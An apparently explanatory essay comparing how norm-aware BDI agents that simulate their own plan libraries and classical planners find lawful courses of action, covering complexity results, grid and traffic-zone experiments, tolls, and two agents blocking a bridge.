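The list of choices is again (2, 1, 1, 1), but option 2 at S now means waiting. If the detour were still open, waiting would be option 3, with a sum of 6, and the agent would drive around the zone. Waiting and taking the detour both reach G at clock 4, so only the developer's order of preferences determines which one the agent chooses.

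The clock also lets the agent store this course as a policy. A policy gives one ordered list of options for each state, and here the agent has to wait at S and then leave it. It can do both because (S, 0) and (S, 1) are different states. If the state contained only the place, the new policy would keep the agent waiting forever.

If the roadworks remain and the original ban returns, in force from clock 2 onwards, the agent has no lawful way to reach G and should drop the goal. But it can lawfully wait at S indefinitely, and each wait produces a new clock reading, so the search never runs out of states. The search stops only if the agent's developer has set a limit.

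Hübner and colleagues justify dropping the goal by arguing that doing nothing is better than pursuing a goal that will violate a norm. This assumes that doing nothing violates no norm. Suppose the agent receives the goal when it is in Z1 at clock 1, just before the original ban begins. Moving to Z2 and waiting both break the norm, so the algorithm drops the goal, and the agent stays in Z1 in continuous violation. If it had pursued the goal, it would have violated the norm for one step and left the zone at the next. The algorithm never simulates the consequences of dropping a goal, so it can't compare these outcomes. Hübner and colleagues leave deliberate violations to future work.

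### Cloning the agent

The implementation uses Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. A Jason agent's choices depend on its whole mental state, including its beliefs, plans and intentions, so there is no table of states and options from which a program could read π. Hübner and colleagues therefore clone the agent. The clone acts in and perceives a simulated environment but otherwise reasons as the original does, so it reproduces the agent's decisions without a separately written model of them.

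The clone differs from the original only in that it can't foresee the future. If it could, it would presumably have to make its own clone before each decision, and that clone would have to do the same.

For the 2026 agent, Hübner and colleagues also clone the normative system. The clone takes its facts from the simulated environment, and the agent checks it for violations. The clone is usually a copy of the NPL program the system already runs, so the norms don't need to be translated into another language. Many Jason applications come with a simulator, but where none exists the developer has to build one, and a poor simulator leads to poor predictions about the norms.

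In the 2025 implementation, when the agent predicts a problem, the goal fails before the agent has acted. The developer's failure plan then calls the search, adds the resulting plan to the library as the preferred option, and tries the goal again. The library therefore grows at runtime, although Hübner and colleagues insist that their alternatives are only new sequences of existing choices. This weakens the argument that the library sets a safety boundary. The developer has verified each plan, but perhaps not the order in which the search combines them, and a step that is harmless in an open square may be dangerous on a level crossing.

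### The traffic zone

In Hübner and colleagues' demonstration, the limited traffic zone lies between the start and the destination on a grid. The agent's library has plans for moving in each of the eight directions, one for idling, and one that ends the task on arrival. The agent ranks its options by the straight-line distance from the next cell to the destination.

This rule ranks idling fairly high. If the destination is several cells due south and the surrounding cells are free, the agent prefers to move south, then southeast or southwest, then to idle. Moving east or west ranks below idling because it would take the agent slightly further from the destination.

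The first norm closes the zone after step 10. The simulation shows that the agent's preferred path, which is also the shortest, would break this norm. The agent could comply by going all the way around the zone, but it finds a shorter lawful path that crosses part of the zone while it is still open, leaves by step 10, and continues outside. Hübner and colleagues describe the early part of this path as "not activating the norm", though the norm comes into force at the same time whatever the agent does.

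They then change the activation condition so that the zone is closed only before step 10. With the same plans, the agent waits for six steps and then takes the shortest path through the zone. This is the clearest result of the demonstration, because the developer changed one line of the norm and nothing in the agent. It is also a better example than the one in their text, where an agent considers waiting at 4:45 pm even though the zone is about to close, from 5 pm to 7 pm.

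If a portal is less than five cells from the destination, a third norm obliges the agent to visit it before arriving. Arrival is the deadline, so an agent that skips the portal breaks the norm in the same state in which it achieves its goal. The simulation detects this only because it tests for violations before it tests for the goal. The agent's preferences don't account for the portal, so the search has to find it by trying lower-ranked moves. Hübner and colleagues explain how the agent would foresee the violation but don't report the path it took.

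The demonstration illustrates the method but doesn't measure its performance. Hübner and colleagues used one grid and report no path lengths, running times or numbers of states searched. They also didn't run a planner or another norm-aware agent on the same problem.

### What the agent could do and what it would do

The agent simulates its own program to predict what it would do, whereas a planner uses the actions available in the environment to find what an agent could do. Hübner and colleagues describe the simulation as computing "the future instead of possible futures", and their claim that it runs in linear time depends on this.

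Suppose a second, more cautious agent at S prefers D1 to Z1. A planner that receives the same map, norm and goal for both agents can't distinguish between them, because its model doesn't include their preferences. The simulation predicts a violation for the original agent but finds a lawful trajectory for the cautious one at the first attempt, so the cautious agent sets off without having considered the zone.

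Once the simulation finds a violation, the agent also has to consider what it could do, but only within the options in its policy. How much this restricts the search depends on the developer. In the seven-place example, the policy lists every move that the map allows, so the agent searches the same routes for alternatives as a planner would.

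## What does each method cost to compute?

Hübner and colleagues claim that simulating the agent's first preferences takes time linear in the number of steps, while planning usually takes exponential time because a planner has to allow for every available action at every step.

If b actions are available in each state, there are bᵈ possible courses of d actions, where b is the branching factor and d is the depth. An agent that can move in eight directions has more than a billion possible courses of ten moves, while the simulation takes ten steps. An eleventh move multiplies the number of courses by eight but adds only one step to the simulation.

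Both figures are correct, but they apply to different tasks. The simulation checks whether one course of action is lawful, while the planner searches for a lawful one. The simulating agent must also search for one whenever its preferred course breaks a norm, and Hübner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this search is exponential. The linear figure therefore covers all of a successful agent's computation only if its first preferences are lawful.

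### How hard is classical planning?

The number bᵈ describes a search that tries everything, and a cleverer algorithm might avoid most of the work. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, examined the difficulty of the problem itself when planning is propositional, meaning that the modeller has already filled in all the variables and a state is a list of facts that are true or false. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

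PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

Part of the proof is an algorithm that needs little memory. It decides whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another by trying every state as the midpoint and applying the same method to each half. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so N never has to exceed 2ⁿ. Since N halves at each level, the algorithm goes only about n levels deep and holds few states in memory at once. But it is slow, because it solves the same halves again and again. The rest of the proof translates any computation that uses polynomial memory into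 a planning problem.

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. It is easier, but still NP-complete, if actions never make a fact false, because a shortest plan then has at most one step per fact. Bylander found polynomial algorithms only under severe restrictions, such as actions with no preconditions, or actions with a single effect and no negative preconditions.

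A norm can take a problem out of that last group. Suppose each action in a chemical plant opens or closes one valve, and requires only that certain other valves be open. A norm against opening valve B while valve A is open adds a negative precondition. The modeller could replace it with the positive fact "A is closed", but if another action requires A to be open, the model needs both facts, and opening A then has two effects. With either the negative precondition or the second effect, the problem belongs to a class that is PSPACE-complete in general.

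The difficulty of planning is still unknown when each action has one precondition and one effect. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a logic solver to find the longest plans that such problems can require. Solvable problems with five facts (32 states) need at most 29 actions, and those with six facts (64 states) need at most 39. If the shortest plans in this class are always polynomial in length, the problem is in NP, because a computer can verify such a plan in polynomial time.

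All these results concern the worst case in a family of problems. Bylander deliberately left out heuristic methods, which solve most, but not all, problems quickly. Practical planners are heuristic.

### Checking a course and finding one

Verifying a given plan is the planner's counterpart to simulation. The verifier starts from the initial state, applies the actions in order, and checks each action's preconditions and each state's norms. Verifying a plan of n actions takes n steps, as does simulating n actions. The simulation's only extra work is computing each action from the agent's policy, because the verifier is given the actions in advance.

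Simulating n steps takes n times as much computation as simulating one. Each step includes choosing an action, updating the environment and the normative state, and testing for a violation. In the Jason implementation, choosing an action means running a full reasoning cycle of the cloned agent. A planner applies an action by changing a few facts, so each of its steps probably takes less computation, but nobody has published measurements of both.

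Finding a lawful plan is harder than checking one. If a plan may have only polynomially many steps, a computer can check it in polynomial time, but deciding whether a lawful one exists is NP-complete. This difference is the sound part of the claim about linear time, but an agent with a plan library also has to find a lawful plan when its preferred one is unlawful.

The agent can reduce the search in two ways. Hübner and colleagues explain that b is only the number of options in the policy, and d is only the number of actions until the agent can return to its first preferences. Suppose a lawful course takes 15 moves, each in one of eight directions, but the agent can return to its first preferences after the sixth. Searching the whole course would involve 8¹⁵ branches, or about 35 trillion, while searching the first six moves involves 8⁶, or about 262,000. The agent also has to simulate the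 remaining nine moves from the end of each branch, which the published formula leaves out, but this adds only about 2.4 million steps.

If violations are rare, the agent seldom needs the search. For example, if a simulation visits 10 states, a search visits 6,415, and one goal in a hundred requires a search, the agent visits an average of about 74 states per goal. But a planner can save time in the same way by storing its plans, checking the old plan when a goal recurs, and replanning only if the old plan fails the check.

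An agent that prefers the alternative closest to its usual choices won't necessarily find it quickly. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) studied a similar task, in which a planner adapts an old plan to a new problem and keeps as many of its steps as possible. They proved that, in the worst case, this is no easier than planning from scratch and can be harder. For some problems that a planner can solve from scratch in polynomial time, adapting an old plan in this way is NP-complete, even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single fact.

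Nebel and Koehler's proof doesn't apply directly to the agent, because they count the steps that the planner keeps, while the agent adds up the ranks of its options. But the proof does remove an intuitive reason to expect that small changes are quick to find. Nebel and Koehler recommend keeping as much of a plan as possible only when the old steps are valuable in themselves, as they might be to a developer who has verified the plans.

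### Long runs and short descriptions

"Linear" in the claim means linear in the number of simulated steps. Complexity results such as Bylander's measure time against the size of the problem's description, which can be far smaller. For example, if the agent's plan is to wait at S until the clock reads 1,000,000 and then leave, the developer writes seven digits for the time, but the simulation takes a million steps. Adding one more zero increases that to ten million steps.

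The same can happen without a clock. Thirty facts allow more than a billion states, and an agent that never has more than one option may pass through all of them before it reaches its goal or breaks a norm.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, studied looping plans, in which the agent can repeat steps and the next step depends on the current state. The Jason plan "step south if that cell is free, then pursue the same goal again" is a loop of this kind. They proved that deciding whether a given looping plan reaches its goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Deciding whether there is a looping plan of limited size that reaches the goal is also PSPACE-complete.

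The proof in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) uses only one action. The states of the planning problem are the configurations of a computer with limited memory, and the action advances the computer by one step. Predicting whether the agent reaches its goal therefore means predicting the result of an arbitrary computation on that computer. The branching factor is 1, so bᵈ is also 1, but the problem is still as hard as planning. If nothing limits the length of a run, then checking a plan and finding one are in the same complexity class in the worst case.

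Uncertain outcomes add to the computation. According to Littman and colleagues, even for a fixed sequence of actions, deciding whether it succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and are closely related to counting the solutions of a logical formula. In uncertain environments, Hübner and colleagues keep the simulation linear by following only the most likely outcome at each step. This makes the prediction weaker. If each of ten steps goes as expected with a probability of 0.9, the whole predicted course has a probability of only about 35%.

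### Runs that never end

The 2026 definition omits the loop test from 2025. Without that test, a simulation has no time bound, because the agent may loop forever without breaking a norm.

In the formal model, if an environment state repeats, the agent will never reach its goal. The policy and the environment model depend only on that state, so the agent will repeat the same actions forever. The normative state may still change, but the agent doesn't take it into account. In a Jason program, a repeated state is weaker evidence of failure, because the agent may have learned something since its last visit and may now choose differently. Stopping the run when a state repeats could then end a run that would have succeeded.

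The loop test can also take more computation than the rest of the simulation. Hübner and colleagues define it as comparing all the states in the history with one another, and the simulation applies it after every step. A program that followed this definition literally would make 166,650 comparisons by the time the history contained 100 states. Comparing only the newest state with the earlier ones would take 4,950. A program that stores the visited states in a hash table needs about one look-up per step. According to *Pruning the Search Space*, a textbook section, checking for loops in this way can increase the work by as little as a constant factor when a search follows one path at a time.

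### Three grids

In 2025, Hübner and colleagues measured the search for alternatives on three grids. The agent starts at the top and must reach a destination at the bottom, past a wall shaped like a bar, a U or an H. As in the traffic-zone demonstration, it can move in eight directions and ranks its moves by straight-line distance. These tests involved no norms; the problem the agent foresees is getting stuck at the wall, moving back and forth.

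The paper compares three ways to start the search. The early strategy begins with the lower-ranked options in the agent's current state, so the agent tends to leave its usual path at once. The late strategy begins with all the options along the simulated path, so the agent can follow its preferences until it is close to the wall. The middle strategy is a compromise between the two.

| Wall | Strategy | States visited | Moves to destination | Departures from first preference |
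|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | early | 8,414 | 15 | 7 |
| Bar | middle | 6,415 | 15 | 4 |
| Bar | late | 2,578 | 19 | 3 |
| U | early | 3,489 | 23 | 3 |
| U | middle | 6,032 | 23 | 3 |
| U | late | 6,890 | 26 | 3 |
| H | early | 12,353 | 25 | 11 |
| H | middle | 11,372 | 25 | 11 |
| H | late | 11,053 | 28 | 11 |

The late strategy visits the fewest states when the wall is a bar and the most when it is a U, and it produces the longest path on every grid. An agent that doesn't know the shape of the wall has no clear computational reason to choose one strategy over another.

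An agent that only simulated its first preferences visited 10 states at the bar, then gave up without moving. The search for a way round, which is the part that resembles planning, visited about 260 to 840 times as many states, so it accounted for almost all the computation.

Many of these visits must have been repeats. In 25 moves on an eight-direction grid, an agent can reach at most 51 × 51 = 2,601 cells, but the early strategy visited 12,353 states at the H. Each simulation counts its states again, even if an earlier one passed through the same cells. Since the agent's first preferences depend only on the cell, the program could compute once per cell whether following them leads to the goal, and store the result. With norms, it would have to store a result for each combination of environment state and normative state.

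### What eight and five options show

Hübner and colleagues then removed the three northward moves from the policy and repeated the test at the H. The number of visited states fell from 12,353 to 7,869 with the early strategy, from 11,372 to 7,353 with the middle one, and from 11,053 to 7,132 with the late one. These are reductions of 35% or 36%, which Hübner and colleagues note is in line with the 37.5% reduction in the number of options.

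This match is hard to reconcile with exponential growth. At the H, the agent departs from its first preference 11 times, so the search must go at least 11 moves deep. If the computation grew as b¹¹, reducing b from eight to five would cut it by more than 99%. The search also visited only about 12,000 states, while 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. The measurements look more like those of a search that expands roughly the same cells in both tests but tries fewer moves from each when b is five.

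The saving also depends on the developer being right that the agent never needs to go north. An agent that started inside a U that opens to the north could not get out under the five-option policy.

### The comparison with 8²⁵

Hübner and colleagues estimate that a classical breadth-first search without pruning would visit about 8²⁵ states at the H, or roughly 4 × 10²². They assume an unbounded grid, but even there only 2,601 cells are within 25 moves of the start. The estimate is so large because it counts every path to a cell as a new state.

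Breadth-first search normally recognises a state it has seen before. *Frontier Search* (Korf, Zhang and colleagues) shows the difference this makes on a grid with four directions. A depth-first search to radius r generates on the order of 3ʳ nodes, while a breadth-first search that removes duplicates generates on the order of r². On the grid with eight directions, a breadth-first search that tried every move from all 2,601 cells would generate about 20,800 successors, the same order of magnitude as the 11,000 to 12,000 states that the agent visited. The comparison is therefore between a measured figure for one method and a worst-case formula for the other.

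Hübner and colleagues also write that their search visits about as many states as an A* implementation, though they give no figures for A*. They explain that the order of the agent's options works as a heuristic. In this test, the agent ranks its moves by straight-line distance to the destination, which is practically the same heuristic a designer would give A*. If the two searches visit similar numbers of states, the experiment is evidence against their method having an exponential advantage over planning, since A* is a standard planning algorithm.

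*Comparison of Different Grid Abstractions for Pathfinding on Maps*, by Björnsson, Enzenberger and colleagues, reports that the computation A* needs on a grid grows with the square of the path length, whatever the shape of the cells. On eight-direction maps of about 50 × 50 to 300 × 300 cells, A* expanded an average of 51 nodes without obstacles, 467 with random obstacles and 511 on maps from the computer game *Baldur's Gate II*. The plain form of IDA*, a related algorithm that doesn't store the states it has visited, often failed to find a path on the larger maps even after expanding millions of nodes. The A* averages aren't directly comparable with the results at the three walls, because the maps differ and expanding one node can generate up to eight states.

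Grids are easy for planners because the number of cells grows only with the square of the distance. Ten vans on a map with 100 places have 100¹⁰ possible arrangements, which is too many to search even if the planner merges repeated states. Norm instances can multiply the number of states further. Here, an agent whose first preferences are lawful needs much less computation to simulate them than a planner needs to search, if the agent's developer has already worked out how to coordinate the vans.

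### Counting states in the seven-place example

Without the norm, a planner for the seven-place example needs at most seven states, one for each place. The ban on the zone makes time relevant, but only three clock values matter: 0, 1, and 2 or more. This gives at most 21 combinations of place and time, of which the agent can reach only 11 from S at clock 0. For example, it can't be at G or D3 after one move.

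The model must merge later clock readings into "2 or more", because otherwise waiting would always produce a new state and the search would have no repeats to remove. The ban on the grid in the 2026 demonstration starts after step 10 and ends at step 1,000, so it needs up to 1,001 clock values, although a short plan reaches only a few of them.

The original agent prefers to enter the zone, while the cautious agent prefers the detour. The table counts the states that each method examines until it finds the detour, with repeated states merged:

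| Method | Original agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, then a search that stops once first preferences succeed | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| Simulation, then a full breadth-first search | 3 + 11 = 14 | 5 |
| Breadth-first planning | 11 | 11 |

The simulation finds the original agent's violation after three states. If the search then tries D1, the agent's second preference, it needs four more states to confirm that the rest of the detour is lawful. If the developer had ranked waiting above D1, the search would first simulate waiting at S and entering the zone too late, which would add two states.

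The policy does not reduce a full breadth-first search here, because it includes every move on the map. The search examines the same 11 states as the planner, in addition to the three from the simulation. Without merging, a search that also kept the unlawful paths would build 56 nodes by the fourth action, counting waiting at G as an option.

### Experiments that compare the methods

No published experiment appears to run anticipatory norm checking and planning with norms on the same problems. Hübner and colleagues didn't use a planner, and Krzisch and Meneguzzi tested only planners. Panagiotidi's largest search with Metric-FF evaluated 664 states, but her problem was pizza delivery, so that figure can't be compared with the thousands of states visited on the grids.

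The closest comparison does not cover norms. In *A Comparison of BDI Based Real-Time Reasoning and HTN Based Planning*, de Silva and Padgham (2004) compared BDI agents with hierarchical task network (HTN) planners, which build plans by breaking tasks down using developer-written recipes. They developed a systematic way to translate between the two systems and ran experiments in different kinds of environments.

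In *Automated Planning and BDI Agents*, Cardoso, Ferrando and Papacchini tested whether off-the-shelf planners are fast enough for BDI agents. They used a programming contest with 50 agents, each of which had to send its next action within four seconds. The planners could meet this deadline. The study shows that planning can be fast enough in practice despite an exponential worst case, but it doesn't show which method is faster under norms.

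The costs are easiest to compare when both methods perform the same task. In the table, b is the number of options in the policy for the agent and the number of available actions for the planner:

| Task | Agent with a plan library | Planner | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one course of n steps | simulate first preferences | verify a plan | n steps for both |
| Find a lawful course of d steps without merging states | search the policy's options | search all available actions | bᵈ courses for both |
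| Find a lawful course with repeated states merged | search the policy's options | search all available actions | b moves from each reachable state for both |
| Check a looping course with no limit on its length | simulate the policy | evaluate a looping plan | PSPACE-complete for both |
| Find a course with no limit on its length | search a policy that offers every action | search all available actions | PSPACE-complete for both |

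## When do the two methods give different answers?

Suppose the agent's policy offers every move on the map, and the planner may return only lawful plans. If both searches finish, they give the same answer on whether a lawful course to the goal exists. They can still choose different courses, because the agent stops searching once it finds that its first preferences are lawful. If the ban on the zone began at clock 3 instead of clock 2, the short route would be lawful and a planner would return it. The cautious agent, which prefers D1, would simulate the detour, find no violation, and drive one move further than necessary.

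### A lawful route missing from the library

Now suppose the developer never thought of the detour, so the agent's only options at S are moving to Z1 and waiting. The simulation finds the violation at Z2. The search finds no lawful course within the limit the developer set, and the agent drops the goal. A planner with the same map returns the detour, because it only needs the map to include the road from S to D1.

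If a complete planner finds no lawful plan, none exists in its model. An agent that simulates its own behaviour considers only the plans in its library, so it may drop its goal even though a lawful plan exists outside the library. It also drops the goal when no lawful plan exists at all, so the developer can't tell from the result whether the library needs another plan.

In 2025, Hübner and colleagues pictured all possible behaviours as points in a square, and the behaviours that a library allows as an ellipse inside it. A small ellipse shortens the search but may contain no behaviour that works in a new environment. An ellipse in the wrong part of the square may miss the best behaviour. In 2026, they suggested future work on adding or changing plans at run time when an agent's library offers no alternative or only costly ones.

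Obligations are more likely than prohibitions to expose such gaps. An agent can often obey a prohibition by choosing other actions it already has, but an obligation may require an action that has nothing to do with the goal. The agent on the grid can visit a portal because visiting takes only movement. If it had to pay a fee there, it could not do so under any of its ten plans.

### A violation worth its price

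Panagiotidi gives the example of a firefighter who must call reinforcements before entering a burning building. If the nearest station is so far away that help would arrive too late, the firefighter may do better to break the rule. She wants agents to be able to make this choice, so she studies norms that the environment enforces but doesn't regiment.

In the seven-place example, a planner that minimises total cost takes the short route whenever the penalty is less than the cost of the extra move. The 2026 agent takes the detour however small the penalty is. In their introduction, Hübner and colleagues mention accepting a violation as a possible response, but their algorithm has no step for it. The function v returns only true or false, so the agent learns that a course breaks a norm but not how serious the violation is.

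A developer could replace v with a function that returns a penalty. The simulation would still take linear time, but it would compute the penalty for only one course of action. To decide whether to accept that penalty, the agent would also have to search for a lawful course and compare the two.

If roadworks close the detour, the agent drops the goal, while the planner drives through the zone however high the penalty is. Neither decision depends on how much the goal is worth. Suppose reaching G is worth 10 and each move costs 1. The short route takes three moves, so the agent is wrong to give up if the penalty is 2 (a total cost of 5), and the planner is wrong to go if it is 50 (a total cost of 53). The modeller can correct the planner by adding an action that abandons the goal at a cost of 10. The agent has no equivalent correction, so a driverless taxi that used the agent's method would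 abandon a passenger in a medical emergency if the only alternative were to speed.

### A toll due by clock 10

Replace the ban with a toll that every driver who leaves S must pay by clock 10. The driver can pay anywhere, and paying takes one step. In NPL, the norm could look like this:

```
norm toll
  : left_start(A)
  -> obligation(A, toll, paid(A), clock(T) & T > 10).
```

The last argument is the deadline. An agent that takes the short route reaches G at clock 3, with the toll unpaid but not overdue. The simulation finds no violation and stops there, so the agent commits to the goal.

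Planners treat the same trip in different ways:

| Method | Does it accept arrival at clock 3 with the toll unpaid? |
|---|---|
| Anticipatory norm checking | yes |
| Panagiotidi's strict goal, with no pending norms | no, the driver must pay first |
| Panagiotidi's relaxed goal, as she words it | yes, because only duties arising from violations count |
| Krzisch and Meneguzzi's search for compliant plans | no, because payment must occur within the plan |
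| Krzisch and Meneguzzi's search for the cheapest plan | only if the penalty is no more than the cost of paying |

For the last two rows, the modeller would write the toll with the `always-within` operator. Krzisch and Meneguzzi interpret a norm over the plan alone, so when a driver stops at clock 3, the planner charges the driver for a toll that isn't due for another seven steps.

The better answer depends on what happens after the plan ends. If the driver will have time to pay later, insisting on payment before arrival is unnecessarily strict. But if the only toll booth is at S and no road leads back there, the violation becomes inevitable as soon as the driver leaves without paying. The simulating agent still approves the trip, whereas a planner with the strict goal has the driver pay before setting off.

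The agent may still not pay the toll when its next goal arrives. Suppose at clock 3 it receives a delivery job that takes ten moves. The new simulation starts from the current normative state, so it includes the unpaid toll and finds a violation at clock 11. The agent can avoid the violation only if its delivery plans happen to include paying tolls. Otherwise it drops the job, stays at G, and breaks the norm anyway.

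A developer could reduce the problem by continuing the simulation until every current deadline has passed. In this example that would take eight more steps, but the simulation would also have to predict what the agent does after reaching its goal.

### A norm that the agent discovers at run time

Someone can give the 2026 agent a new norm just by adding it to the NPL program that the agent clones, without writing new plans. Hübner and colleagues point out that the new norm also constrains agents of the same type that arrive later.

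With Panagiotidi's encoding, someone has to add a new norm's predicates to the planning model, update every action and perhaps change the goal before the planner can run again. Not all planning with norms requires this rewriting. Krzisch and Meneguzzi's planners test norms separately from the action model, so a new norm requires a new search but no new encoding.

Panagiotidi wants agents to learn of new norms while they operate and to regenerate their plans, but her thesis covers only norms that already exist and that the agent adopts by default. It therefore doesn't test how an agent would acquire a norm. Hübner and colleagues changed the norm between runs, so their work doesn't show what happens when a norm appears halfway through a journey.

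In the published algorithm, the agent checks norms only when it receives a new goal, so it would not notice a ban announced after it has set off. The 2025 Jason implementation runs a simulation whenever the agent selects a plan for a goal. The plans for the grid pursue the same goal again after every move, so an agent built this way should notice the ban at its next move. If a plan contained a list of fifty moves, the agent might make all fifty before checking again.

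An agent that uses a planner can check the rest of its current plan against a new norm and replan only if the check fails.

Both methods also depend on the facts in their models. If the new norm bans diesel vehicles and the model doesn't record what fuel a vehicle uses, neither method can predict a violation.

### Does a fixed library make an agent safer?

Panagiotidi argues that developers can't hard-code norms into an agent because they don't always know the norms of the society it will join. She also argues that calling a planner, instead of relying on ready-made plans, makes the agent more flexible and lets it replan on demand. The first argument doesn't count against plan libraries in general, because the 2026 agent's library contains no norms and the agent learns them at run time.

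The second argument, which Krzisch and Meneguzzi share, assumes that the action model allows useful behaviour the developer didn't think of, which is plausible in a large domain. It also assumes that the model describes everything that makes an action dangerous. If a modeller includes a track through a school playground as an ordinary road, a planner will use it whenever it is the shortest route, unless a norm or a precondition excludes it.

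Hübner and colleagues assume that verified plans remain safe in any order, but checking each plan separately doesn't guarantee this. A plan for entering a tunnel may be safe when the road ahead is clear, and a plan for waiting with the engine running may be safe in the open, but an agent that enters the tunnel and then waits there could fill it with exhaust fumes. The simulation would detect this only if a norm prohibited it.

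A stronger check would solve the problem by verifying that every plan, started in any safe state where its context is true, passes only through safe states and ends in one. Any sequence of such plans is then safe, because each plan starts in the safe state where the previous one ended. But if each plan contains just one action, a planner can have the same guarantee by using the plan's context as the action's precondition.

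The library has a clearer advantage when a plan keeps several actions together. For example, a plan for a level crossing might be to close the barriers, send the train through, and reopen the barriers. A planner that works with the three actions separately could send the train through first, unless the modeller has made closed barriers a precondition for sending it.

The grid experiments don't show this advantage, because each plan there makes a single move before returning to the library. In 2025, Hübner and colleagues noted that the policy with all eight directions makes every behaviour possible, so a library like that can't stop an agent from doing anything a planner might do. They also advised developers to provide more options, which makes alternatives easier to find but leaves more combinations to verify. None of these papers reports how often either method produces an unsafe course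 of action, so the case for the safety boundary depends on how well the developer has verified the plans.

### Errors in the environment model

Both methods can approve an unlawful course of action if their models are wrong. If the ban begins at clock 3, the short route takes the agent through Z2 at clock 2 and is lawful in the model. If traffic delays the agent by one step at Z1, it reaches Z2 at clock 3 and breaks the norm. A planner and an agent that prefers Z1 would both choose this route, because neither model includes delays. The agent on the 2026 grid takes a similar risk when it saves time by crossing part of the zone and leaving by step 10.

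The two methods differ when something unexpected happens. The simulating agent's original policy has options for every state, so the agent can keep acting from an unexpected one, although its next action may break a norm. A classical plan lists actions for one predicted trajectory, so if the world departs from that trajectory, the agent has to check whether the remaining actions still work and may have to plan again.

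### A grid with changing walls

The 2025 paper tests anticipation in an environment that changes on its own. The simulation follows the most likely result of each action and multiplies these results' probabilities together. If the product falls below the required certainty, the simulation stops and returns an empty history, as it does when it predicts a problem.

If every predicted step has a probability of 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 lets the agent look 10 steps ahead, and a threshold of 0.3 lets it look 119. The agent repeats the simulation as it moves. When its first preferences fail the test, it searches for alternatives, and if it finds none, it takes a random option in case conditions improve.

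Hübner and colleagues had the agent cross a grid in which pieces of wall appeared and disappeared at random. The change rate p ranged from 0, for a grid that never changed, to 1, for a grid that changed after every action. The destination was 19 rows below the start. An episode counted as a failure if the agent visited more than 13,000 states in its simulations, which stood in for a time limit. They ran 1,415 episodes with a threshold of 0.9:

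| Change rate | Result |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | the shortest paths, but a lot of searching |
| about 0.1 | the agent crossed in only 30% of episodes |
| about 0.2 | the worst combination of path length and search |
| above 0.4 | random choice gave paths of similar length without any search |
| above 0.5 | little searching and a high success rate |

The success rate was low near 0.1 because of the computing limit of 13,000 states. The grid was stable enough for the agent to search far ahead, and the search often reached that limit. At 0.2, the agent also made detours around walls that were likely to disappear before it reached them. In faster-changing grids, the simulation soon fell below the threshold, so the agent mostly moved at random until a path opened.

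In the comparison version, the agent picked a random option whenever it foresaw a problem. It never searched, so the computing limit couldn't stop it. It always crossed the grid, but its paths were long when the walls changed slowly. In this experiment, searching was therefore a poor use of computation in a fast-changing grid, but it produced shorter paths in a nearly static one.

Hübner and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in another 6,600 episodes. They recommend a threshold of about 0.3 for a change rate of 0.1, 0.7 for a rate of 0.5, and 0.9 for a rate of 0.8. A high threshold suits a fast-changing grid because it makes the agent give up on prediction sooner. The recommendation of 0.3 is uncertain, because they also report finding no configuration in which a threshold of 0.3 or less was a good choice. They caution that the specific numbers apply only to this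 grid.

Random choice may not work as well when agents must follow norms, which these experiments didn't include. A bad random move on this grid wastes a step, but near a closed zone it could break the law. The algorithm doesn't check a random move before making it, so an agent that must respect norms would need at least to simulate that move first.

A planner would face similar difficulties with moving walls, since its plans would also go out of date, but nobody ran one on this grid. Either method can also make an agent slow to react if it has to finish searching before it looks at the world again. In Hübner and colleagues' example, the agent is unaware of any change during a ten-minute search. They suggest running the search in parallel but leave this to future work.

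### Two agents at a bridge

Other agents are harder to predict than walls because they may also be making predictions. In *Anticipatory Thinking in Multi-Agent Contexts*, Hübner, Burattini and colleagues study two agents on opposite sides of a river who both want to cross a bridge too narrow for them to pass each other. If both follow their first preferences, they meet in the middle and block each other forever.

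An agent that anticipates now simulates everyone. At each step, the environment model takes every agent's first preference and returns the next state. The agent needs to know what those preferences are, so it might ask the others, learn from their behaviour, or assume that they decide as it does. The experiment compares six cases:

| Agent 1, on foreseeing the block | Agent 2, on foreseeing the block | Agents that cross | States visited |
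|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't anticipate | doesn't anticipate | 0 | none |
| gives up | doesn't anticipate | 1 | 25 |
| waits and tries again | doesn't anticipate | 2 | 300 |
| searches for alternatives | doesn't anticipate | 2 | 7,111 |
| gives up | gives up | 0 | 25 each |
| searches for alternatives | searches for alternatives | 0 | 7,111 each |

Both agents cross only when exactly one of them anticipates. In those cases, Agent 1 stays idle for 14 steps while Agent 2 crosses, then follows. Waiting and trying again achieves this while visiting about 4% as many states as the search. However, it works only because the developer chose idling as the default and the bridge clears without Agent 1's help.

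When both agents search, they find the same solution, so both wait for 14 steps, then enter the bridge together and block each other. Each agent assumes in its simulation that the other will take its first preference, which is false when the other agent anticipates too.

A norm giving Agent 1 priority would not be enough to solve this with the present simulation. Agent 2 would foresee that entering the bridge breaks the norm, so it would wait. But Agent 1's model of Agent 2 contains only first preferences, which ignore norms, so Agent 1 would still expect to meet Agent 2 on the bridge and would also wait. The norm would help only if each agent predicted that the other would obey it.

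Planning for each agent separately can fail in the same way. If two planners each assume that the other agent will drive straight across, both may decide to wait. A single planner that controls both agents can send one across first. Hübner and colleagues accept that a proper solution requires either this central view or a way for the agents to coordinate, and suggest adding coordination actions to the agents' options. Panagiotidi's thesis excludes planning for several agents, so its experiments don't test this case either.

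## Which norm-aware agents lie between the two methods?

Many norm-aware agents use a plan library rather than planning from single actions, but they don't simulate the whole pursuit of a goal. Instead, they look less far ahead when checking norms, weigh norms against deadlines, or leave part of the work to a planner.

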